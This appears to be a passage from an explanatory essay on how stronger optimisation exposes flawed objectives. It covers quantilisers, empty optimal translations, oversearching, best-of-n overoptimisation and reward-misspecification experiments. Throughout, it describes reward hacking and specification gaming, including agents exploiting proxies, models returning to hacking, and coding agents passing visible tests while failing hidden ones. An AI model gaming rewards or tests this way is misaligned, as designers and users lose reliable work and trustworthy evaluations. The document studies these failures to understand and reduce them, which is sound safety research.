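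People consider few plans, yet they still fall into cults and invent murderous ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. This is some evidence that even a limited search can be dangerous. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas about as often as that society does. Turner accepted that people get fooled and said the example had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. But he maintained that intelligent agents would at least try to avoid such thoughts, whereas an actor that wants high ratings would seek them out.

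Turner's argument gives good reason to doubt that a capable agent would pursue plans that score well only through errors in its own evaluation. The objection that limits the argument most is that it gives much less reason to doubt that the agent would pursue extreme plans it has evaluated correctly by a slightly wrong standard. Suppose an AI wants diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs slightly from its designers' concept, and it finds a way to make enormous numbers of things that only it would call diamonds. It has made no mistake by its own standards, so a habit of avoiding self-deception gives it no reason to stop. The same is true of Russell's cancer system, in which the tumours really do speed up the trials.

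### Direct and amortised optimisation

Part of this dispute is about two kinds of optimiser, which Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes by when they search. A *direct* optimiser searches each time it makes a decision, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves and replies before each turn. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from many past problems to their solutions, then applies it to a new problem without searching again. The term comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many answers that each need little.

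With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortised optimiser only becomes a perfect model of the solutions its training data would lead one to expect. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book exists in the training data, so a better model would more accurately imitate present-day people guessing at the book's contents.

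The two kinds therefore raise different safety problems. Given enough computation, a direct optimiser can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortised system tends to stay near what it learned. Its designers can influence it through the training data as well as the reward, and the main danger is that it generalises badly. Millidge thinks amortised systems are likely to be much safer overall. He expects advanced AI to be a mixture in which the amortised part dominates, though he says he is highly uncertain. AlphaGo had already combined the two when he wrote, using learned judgement to suggest promising moves and direct search to examine them.

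Language models now combine amortised and direct optimisation too. A model that produces one word at a time with no reasoning is almost entirely amortised. Millidge describes step-by-step reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimisation, because the model can write down an idea, examine it and try another. He thought a single pass through a network was a poor place for a powerful search to develop, since the pass has a fixed length and can't easily branch. He was less sure about systems that could store intermediate results on a scratchpad, as models that reason at length now do.

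Repeated sampling adds another layer of search, in which the model proposes many answers and a test or a second model picks one. *humans dont just sample*, a 2026 blog post on coding agents, derives a reference line in which performance, measured in the Elo points used to rank chess players, rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing effort. On that line, going from ten samples to a hundred gains about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. The post also compares agents with people on a two-week programming contest from 2022. The agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best people kept improving until the end. Another blog post, *vibe research* (2026), discusses the argument, made in two papers, that sampling differently from a base model, which has had no further training in reasoning, can recover a surprising amount of reasoning ability. If so, some apparently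 new ability was already in the base model's distribution, and the search only had to find it.

Tools can make search far more efficient by giving feedback along the way. If a plan has ten steps and the model has a 1% chance of proposing each one correctly, sampling whole plans would take about 10²⁰ tries. If a tool confirms each correct step as soon as the model proposes it, about a thousand tries are enough. A coding agent that runs tests after every change gets this kind of feedback whenever the tests reward partial progress. An agent looking for a way to disempower people would get little such feedback, so it would need a model of the world good enough to replace the tests.

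Today's systems are neither the exhaustive planners of the older arguments nor pure imitators. Their imperfect search alone is not a good reason to expect them to stay safe, because optimisers keep improving and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve them. Bensinger grants in a footnote that his random plans are a poor model of machine learning, but he adds that people trust plans in ordinary life because the plans are weak or because human brains made them, and that machine learning systems "won't stay weak indefinitely". Past behaviour may also be a poor guide. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an account of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, says that failures in which a system's own optimisation works against its designers may not appear until the optimisation is powerful enough. A reason for safety that still holds as search improves has to come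 from somewhere else, such as the agent's values or a deliberate limit on how it chooses.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, designed a limit of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which appeared in 2016. Her *quantiliser* starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so if q is 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what a person might do. At 100% it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action a person might conceivably take.

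*Embedded Agency* compares choosing a plan to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very probably safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. A maximiser might pick the rotten one every time, because whatever makes it rotten also makes it score well.

The mathematics is short. Write D(a) for the chance that the trusted distribution picks action a, and Q(a) for the chance that the quantiliser does. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction, which had total probability q, and scales up what remains until the probabilities add to 1. The scaling factor is 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

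Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the score ignores and which is never negative. Multiply both sides by the cost and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

A quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of imitating the trusted distribution. If a person would cause some disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q at 1% will cause it at most once in ten thousand, and will reach that rate only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. A maximiser given the same options could cause the disaster every time.

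A similar limit applies to choosing the best of n samples, since an action can't be chosen unless it is sampled, and the chance of that is at most n times D(a). With 100 samples, the one-in-a-million disaster again has at most a one in ten thousand chance of being chosen. But developers can always draw more samples. With a million, the disaster has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and it will be chosen if it scores highest.

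This bound covers a single decision. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilisers to behave poorly in repeated games, and a simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, and a person has a 1% chance of taking each one, so a one-in-a-million chance of taking all three. A quantiliser that samples each step separately from the top 1% would be certain to take all three if each were the best-scoring option at the time. Sampling the whole plan at once would restore the limit of one in ten thousand, but an agent that reacts to events can't always commit to a complete plan in advance.

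Someone must also supply the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human text and asking it how a good person would do the task. The model might imitate someone who only believes he is good. Asking for a good and extremely capable person gets better answers but moves further from ordinary behaviour. The model might then play a brilliant biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. With more samples and harder selection, it might play a deceptive AI pretending to be the biologist. The 1/q limit still holds, but it multiplies a risk that nobody has measured. A few thousand harmless samples can't show that the chance of disaster is only one in a million.

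The guarantee can also fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that it requires an upper limit on the hidden benefits. If half of what people do has a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half has a hidden cost of 10, imitating them does no hidden harm on average. But a quantiliser with q at 50% might keep exactly the harmful half, with an average hidden cost of 10.

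Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted distribution. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning found a scoring exploit in each task. One had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so it leaned until it fell over. A pinball player learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilisers did better than these agents on all three tasks by the designer's real standard. A quantiliser with q at 1% also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. The pinball data consisted of 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games.

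Turner showed that a quantiliser drawing from a uniform distribution is still retargetable, so it can still tend to seek power. Taylor hoped that a human-like distribution would make it rare enough to begin with for an agent to seize resources or build a new maximiser to do the job. An agent that accepts any good-enough result might find building a maximiser an excellent shortcut.

The limit on harm also limits usefulness, because the inequality applies equally to disasters and breakthroughs. If a person would come up with a cure for some cancer once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with q at 1% will do so at most once in ten million. Finding the cure reliably would need q near one in a billion, and at that setting the bound allows the one-in-a-million disaster to happen every time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that the simplest method has to draw about 1/q samples for each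 answer, and suggests that training a larger model for longer might be a better use of the computing power.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar judgement about optimising less strongly in general. It expects this to reduce performance significantly, because it weakens all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part, and doesn't expect it to be cost-effective. The paper is more favourable to shortening the time horizon used in training. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents received no training updates from outcomes beyond a short horizon, while a separate approval signal guided them towards actions that would be useful later. This prevented reward hacks that take several steps to set up, including one in a task where an agent writes tests and then the code to pass them. The agents could still search hard for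 a good next step, but training no longer rewarded them for preparing an exploit several steps ahead.

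## Experiments that compare exhaustive with ordinary search

Nobody can score every plan open to a capable agent, so claims about what an exhaustive search would choose rest mostly on argument. For a few much smaller problems, researchers have found the highest-scoring option and compared it with what an ordinary search returns under the same objective. The most striking result comes from machine translation, where the highest-scoring output was often empty.

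### The best-scoring translation

A neural translation program writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and to an end marker that finishes the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and end marker, and the search looks for the most probable translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 words.

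*Greedy search* takes the most likely word at every step, so it can miss a better sentence that starts with a less likely word. *Beam search* keeps several unfinished translations at once. With a beam of ten, it extends each of the ten by every possible word, keeps the ten most likely results, and repeats until the most likely one is complete. The *Beam Search* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the amount of computation as beam width times vocabulary size times length, or about 6.4 million scores for a 20-word sentence.

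In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to compute the argmax, the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. Their method relies on the fact that a translation's probability can only fall as it gets longer, because each new word multiplies it by a number below 1. They first ran beam search and noted the probability of its answer, say one in a million. A second search then built possible translations one after another, word by word, and abandoned each as soon as its probability fell below one in a million, since more words could only lower it further. Whenever this search completed a more probable translation, that translation's probability became the new threshold. Once the search had completed or abandoned every possibility, the most probable translation found was certain to be the argmax.

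The experiment used 2,169 English news sentences and a model that translated them into German. It measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one and penalises translations that are too short.

| Search | Missed the optimum | Empty translations | Length relative to human translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
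| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For just over half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no words. BLEU compares words, not meanings, so a good paraphrase can score low, but that can't explain a fall from 30.3 to 2.1.

An empty translation can be more probable than a good one because each added word lowers a translation's total probability. If a good 20-word translation has an average probability of 0.7 per word, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. If the model gives the end marker a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, the empty translation is more probable. At 40 words, the good translation's probability drops to about 1 in 1.6 million, far below that of the empty one. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than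 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Beam search misses the blank translation even though reaching it takes only one step, which is choosing the end marker first. If the end marker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first and ten words are likelier, it drops out of the beam immediately. Translations that begin with those words become less probable than the blank only many words later, after the search has discarded it.

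Widening the beam did little to help the search find the optimum. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of ten and still missed it for 53.6% of sentences. Quality also fell as the beam grew, because the translations became too short. Translation researchers call this the "beam search curse", and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists it among the field's problems. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that their system needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

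Empty translations were less often the most probable output in a larger and more carefully tuned system, which scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. In two systems with different network designs, the figures were 41.2% and 47.7%.

### Repairing the objective

Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring every translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, but exact search then returned many that were only 30% to 50% as long as the source. Like the imagined rule against touching people's facial muscles, the ban removed one bad answer without changing the scoring that had favored it.

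Fixing the length more tightly worked much better. When the researchers limited exact search to translations of the same length as the beam-search answer, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. When they used the length of the human translation instead, exact search scored 37.9. These scores are higher than those in the table because they cover only the 48.3% of test sentences for which the search finished within a day on one processor.

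They also tried a common correction that divides the model's score for a translation by the translation's length. With it, exact search scored 36.4 on the same sentences, up from 27.2 without it but still below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search reached without the correction. Exhaustive search therefore made translations much worse under the uncorrected objective but only slightly worse under others, which suggests that most of the damage came from one flaw in how the model scored length.

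*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) examined the translations themselves, using a Chinese-to-English model whose most probable output was empty for 57.7% of sentences. It searched for the most probable translation of each exact length up to 12 tokens. When the length was enough for a full sentence, the result was nearly always fluent and relevant. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output overall was empty, but it was only about five times as probable as the best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

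### Tasks with one right answer

In some language tasks, the highest-scoring output is usually a good one. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that put a word into a required grammatical form, such as turning the German *Bruder* (brother) into the genitive plural *Brüder*. They tested two kinds of model on 90 languages. With the better one, greedy search missed the highest-scoring output less than 1% of the time, and a beam of ten essentially never missed it. That output was never empty. Exact search got 90.37% of the forms right and greedy search 90.34%. By contrast, when they trained a translation model, a beam of 100 still missed the highest-scoring output for 44.3% of sentences.

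Their other model, of an older type, had an empty string as its most probable output for 2.03% of words, mostly in languages with little training data. The rate was highest, at 81.25% of test words, for Zarma, a West African language with 56 training examples. Forster and colleagues suggested that translation goes wrong more often either because a sentence has many correct translations while a word usually has one correct form, or because translation models have too little data for so large a task. They could not tell which explanation was right.

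Yoshida and colleagues make a strong case that having many correct answers could make a model's most probable output junk, even if the model is perfectly trained. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten junk outputs instead. A perfect model copies these frequencies, so a junk output becomes the most probable one only if more than a third of the examples are junk. But if the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, there might be 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers. Each would then be so improbable that junk in one training example per trillion would be enough to make a junk output the most probable. Someone who sampled from the model would still see junk only about once in a trillion tries.

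The paper's argument also works in reverse, since exhaustive search can return something better than ordinary sampling almost ever would. Imagine a model trained on good 100-word stories in which every word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. A sampled story will contain about ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 will contain none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelt.) The most probable story, which exhaustive search would return, has no mistakes. Whether exhaustive search does better depends on what kind of flaw the objective contains.

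Speech recognition resembles inflection because a recording usually has one correct transcript. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) found that in at most 1% of cases, beam search missed a correct transcript that the model scored higher than the one the search returned. This figure excludes cases where the missed, higher-scoring transcript was wrong, so it can't rule out that the model's highest-scoring output is a bad one, like the blank translation.

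### Larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable outputs of general language models. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further trained on short stories, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA that other researchers trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Task | Optimum is empty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Completing a story | 28.7% |
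| LLaMA | Responding to instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Responding to instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Responding to instructions | 7.7% |

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor further training seems to cure bad optima. That is fair but incomplete, because the table shows that training on complete answers made blank outputs much rarer. Other kinds of bad output remained. Alpaca's optimum was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece copied from the instruction. LLaMA did best on factual questions with a single answer, while the blanks from Alpaca and Guanaco mostly came from open-ended requests. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), which reviews earlier experiments, also reports that bad optima are more common when a task constrains the output less, although researchers disagree about how to measure this.

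Published exact searches appear to stop well short of the largest models of 2025 and 2026, so we don't know whether those models' most probable answers are also junk. Users would rarely see those answers anyway. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a random draw almost never produces the single most probable text. If the likeliest word has a 50% chance at every step, a 100-word text made only of those words appears about once in 10³⁰ draws. Greedy search does take the likeliest word each time, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, reports that developers still use it widely. Its typical fault is repetitive, predictable prose, and it isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text overall.

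### How far a blank page resembles a catastrophic plan

The translation experiments support one part of the risk arguments well. A system can produce useful work even though the highest-scoring output under its objective is worthless, and ordinary testing won't reveal this if the search never reaches that output. The protection that comes from a limited search can also disappear suddenly. Increasing the beam search tenfold barely brought the program closer to the optimum, but a better algorithm found it for every sentence.

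In most other ways, a blank page is very different from a plan to disempower humanity. Producing it takes one step, nobody resists it, and the program can calculate its score immediately. On the four-grade scale, it is a scoring exploit at most.

The search method that found the blank translation wouldn't find a catastrophic plan. It abandons an unfinished translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far, because adding words can't raise that probability. A plan's value often arrives at the end, as with the cleaning robot and the camera, so a planner can't safely abandon a plan just because it has earned nothing yet. Even in translation, the method relies on short answers like the blank, whose high probability lets the search abandon most alternatives early. Without such an answer, the search slows down enormously.

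The objectives also differ. A language model has to divide its probability among all the good answers, so each gets a small share. But a thousand good plans can all earn the full reward for curing patients or tidying rooms. This division of probability makes a blank translation the most probable output, but it gives no reason to expect a strange plan to earn the highest reward.

### Oversearching in rule learning

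Rule learning, an older branch of machine learning, offers a test in which good candidates can have different scores. A rule learner searches past records for rules that predict a category, such as "if a customer is under 25 and pays monthly, expect a cancellation". Hill-climbing, a form of local search, starts with a rule that covers everyone and adds the most helpful condition at each step. Beam search develops several rules at once.

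Quinlan and Cameron-Jones's *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning* (1995) found that more extensive search made predictions less accurate on many of the real datasets they tried. They scored each rule by its *Laplace estimate*, (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), where p is the number of records it covers that belong to the category it predicts and n is the number that don't. A rule that is right about three records out of three scores 0.80, while one that is right about 40 out of 45 scores 0.87. The added 1 and 2 make it harder for a rule to score well by being right about a few records by chance.

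Quinlan and Cameron-Jones speculated that any dataset contains "fluke theories", which fit the known records well but predict new ones badly. Suppose half of all customers cancel. A useless rule that covers five customers has a 1 in 32 chance of being right about all five. If a search tries ten such rules, and their results are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one will look perfect. With 200 rules, the chance is over 99%. *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces oversearching to comparing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, here measured on past records. The optimiser's curse arises in the same way.

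Quinlan and Cameron-Jones proposed a *layered search* that begins greedily and widens its beam in stages. According to Harris, Panangadan and Prasanna's *GPU-Accelerated Parameter Optimization for Classification Rule Learning*, the search stops when two successive widenings fail to find a better rule. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones often got more accurate predictions with layered search than with greedy search or a moderately wide beam. Webb (1996), in *A heuristic covering algorithm has higher predictive accuracy than learning all rules*, also found limited search more accurate than a system that learned and used every possible rule.

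Later work found that whether extra search does harm depends on the formula used to score rules. The 1995 study used a single formula, and its widest search, a beam of 512, only approximated an exhaustive search. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, ran a true exhaustive search with nine formulas on 22 datasets. Extra search improved accuracy when the formula was the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct prediction inside and outside the group a rule covers. It reduced accuracy with a more complex formula that weighs the correct cases a rule covers against the incorrect ones. With the Laplace estimate, accuracy rose and fell with no steady trend.

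These effects were small. Across all beam widths, average accuracy stayed between 77% and 79% with the odds ratio and between 80% and 82% with the complex formula. The complex formula was therefore still the better one to use, even though more search reduced its accuracy. Janssen and Fürnkranz noticed that formulas which do well with hill-climbing usually gain nothing from a wider search. One possible reason is that researchers favour formulas that work with the search they already have, and such formulas may depend on that search missing some candidates.

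Unlike the blank translations, the best-scoring rules were slightly more complicated than the ones hill-climbing found. In a poster on the same experiments, Janssen and Fürnkranz report that exhaustive search raised the average number of conditions per rule for seven of the eight scoring formulas they list. When rules were scored by the share of covered records they got right, the average rose from 2.63 conditions to 3.26. This is some evidence that a bad optimum needn't be simple, although a rule with one extra condition is still much simpler than an elaborate plan.

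Harris and colleagues tested whether a better score could make wide searches more useful. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets and used held-out parts of the training data to choose settings for each. Choosing only the beam width hardly helped. The resulting rules were more precise on new data than those from a standard beam of five in 419 datasets and less precise in 403. When they also adjusted how strongly the score favoured rules that cover many records, the rules were more precise in 511 datasets and less precise in 416, and the procedure chose wide beams more often. Wider searches find more rules that look good by chance, and a score that requires stronger evidence can reject many of them.

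## Experiments that increase optimisation pressure step by step

Exact search found the highest-scoring outputs for translation, but for most objectives nobody can do this. Researchers can still strengthen a search in steps and look at what it returns at each step. They track both the proxy that the search is raising and the *true reward*, a second measure that is closer to what the designers want. *Overoptimisation* begins when the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

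### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to increase optimisation pressure with a language model is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one a *reward model* scores highest. A reward model is a network trained on many comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Raising n strengthens the search without changing the language model.

Researchers usually measure the pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the selected answers and the starting distribution. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each answer, and average this over the answers that selection returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. For best-of-n sampling the result is

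KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking everything the model might write from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking. The best of n has density n × u^(n−1) at rank u, so selection makes an answer at that rank n × u^(n−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Over the selected answers, log u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm is log n − (n − 1)/n. This puts the best of 16 about 1.8 nats from the starting distribution, and the best of 1,000 about 5.9. After that, each tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3 nats.

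The formula assumes that the answers all differ. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives an upper bound that allows for repeated answers. If a model gives only two answers, equally often, the best of 1,000 samples is almost always the better one. Selection has then only doubled that answer's probability, a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats.

### How a search finds a rare exploit

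If each sample has a probability p of containing a given kind of answer, the chance that at least one of N samples contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this formula for correct answers, but it also applies to exploits. If a model proposes an exploit once in a million tries, a million samples have a 63% chance of including it, as with the one-in-a-million disaster in the discussion of quantilisers. Three million samples have a 95% chance, but a thousand have only 0.1%. An experimenter who stops at a thousand will almost certainly miss the exploit, even if it would beat every other answer.

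Once the model has found the exploit, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the exploit again. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so finding the exploit on the next prompt takes another million samples. If each rewarded use during training makes the exploit ten times as likely, the first use takes about a million tries, the second another 100,000, the third 10,000, and so on. After about 1.1 million tries, the model uses the exploit nearly every time, and 90% of those tries came before the first use.

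The exploit also has to yield more reward than the alternatives. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests what makes small language models return to reward hacking after they have stopped and begun solving problems properly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, did. Limiting how many correct answers could count towards each update made both models return to hacking sooner.

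Divergence from the starting distribution poorly predicts how often a rare exploit will appear. With a divergence of 1.8 nats, a trained model could produce an exploit about one time in six that originally had a one-in-a-million chance, provided the relative probabilities of all other outputs stayed the same. Best-of-16 sampling has about the same divergence but would return that exploit on at most one in 62,500 prompts on average.

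### A reward model in place of people

Until 2022, nobody had carefully measured how much optimisation pressure a reward model could withstand, because paying people to judge the output at every step cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

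The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α sets how fast it grows at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. The best-of-n curve, chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

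For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples, and loses its whole gain at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Nobody will draw that many samples, so best-of-n won't reach that point in practice. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts where the last one finished. Gao and colleagues found that its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

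The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores instead of equal divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Gains faded more slowly with larger proxy models, and more training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's, and it did not exploit the proxy any more than the smaller model did.

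Gao and colleagues think the decline happened mainly because the search moved outside the range of answers on which the proxy had been accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen optimised models write very long answers in other experiments. Their own models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They did not expect their results to cover models that do, and warned that the curves may not hold once models are able to.

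### Later tests of the rise and fall

The peak has also appeared in other settings, but the formulas are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. A curve with the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula fitted about equally well.

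Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They wanted to know how much pressure a proxy can take when it has learned from M comparisons. For divergence K, their theory limits the gain in true reward to

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm of the amount of data, extra pressure has nothing left to gain. In the experiments, the best gain grew roughly with √log M, so data helped slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The theory draws the true reward of each answer independently from a bell curve. It therefore says a lot about wasted effort and very little about rare disasters.

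The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so more sampling can't do systematic harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the true reward can change as n grows: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. They state a theorem that any true reward that is bounded and never negative can change direction at most once.

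That is too general. Suppose answers are either good (1) or bad (0), and the proxy ranks them so that the bottom half are bad, those from there up to the top 1% are good, and the top 1% are bad except for the top 0.01%, which are good. A single sample is good 49% of the time, the best of ten 90%, the best of 1,000 only 10%, and the best of 100,000 almost always. The true reward rises, falls and then rises again as the number of samples grows. The theorem holds for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once going up the ranking, but a developer can't check that for answers too rare to sample. Steady improvement up to a thousand samples is therefore weak evidence about what a million would return.

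Errors at the top of the ranking matter even with fairly few samples. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 samples, a gentler rule that sometimes passes over the highest-scoring answer got about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. This makes sense because 50 samples have a 92% chance of including an answer from the top 5%. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) found that best-of-n is also vulnerable to reward hacking when success is measured by how often an answer beats a rival. They designed a variant that provably removes the problem in that setting.

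Overoptimisation also appears in the training of tool-using agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length of its output didn't fix this, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

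### Sudden drops in more capable agents

The other main experiment of 2022 increased the agent's capability. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations with nine flawed rewards. Some rewards gave too little weight to something that mattered, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers varied the size of the agent's network by factors of between a hundred and ten thousand.

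| Simulation | Agent's job | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive some of the cars so that everyone's journey is short and smooth | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | Set the level of social distancing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Fly a plane along a river | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

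The clearest sudden drop came at a motorway junction, where the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks drove the car from the slip road into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't slow down, but the stopped car made no progress. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a *phase transition*.

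The researchers also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had caused no drop with the same flawed reward. Finer control of the cars barely changed the proxy reward but lowered the true reward. Increasing the amount of random COVID testing, which showed the agent more of the infections, slightly lowered the true reward. Whether a proxy looks safe can depend on which kind of capability the researchers increase.

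Checking in advance whether a proxy correlated with the true reward gave little protection, because the correlation was strongly positive in most cases, including some where the true reward later fell. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared each agent with a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of these results count as failures only because of the true reward the researchers chose. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see an emergency. The larger glucose agent reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, making treatment more expensive. A health service might well prefer both agents to the smaller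 ones.

*SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found a trend that seems to run the other way. It compares agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. The gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one. The two results are compatible, because more capability is most dangerous where the proxy score can still rise. Pan and colleagues trained every agent on the flawed reward, and larger networks could still raise their score by stopping the car. In *SpecBench*, both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, so extra ability could add little to the visible score but could still help the models write software that worked.

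### Why the size of rare errors matters

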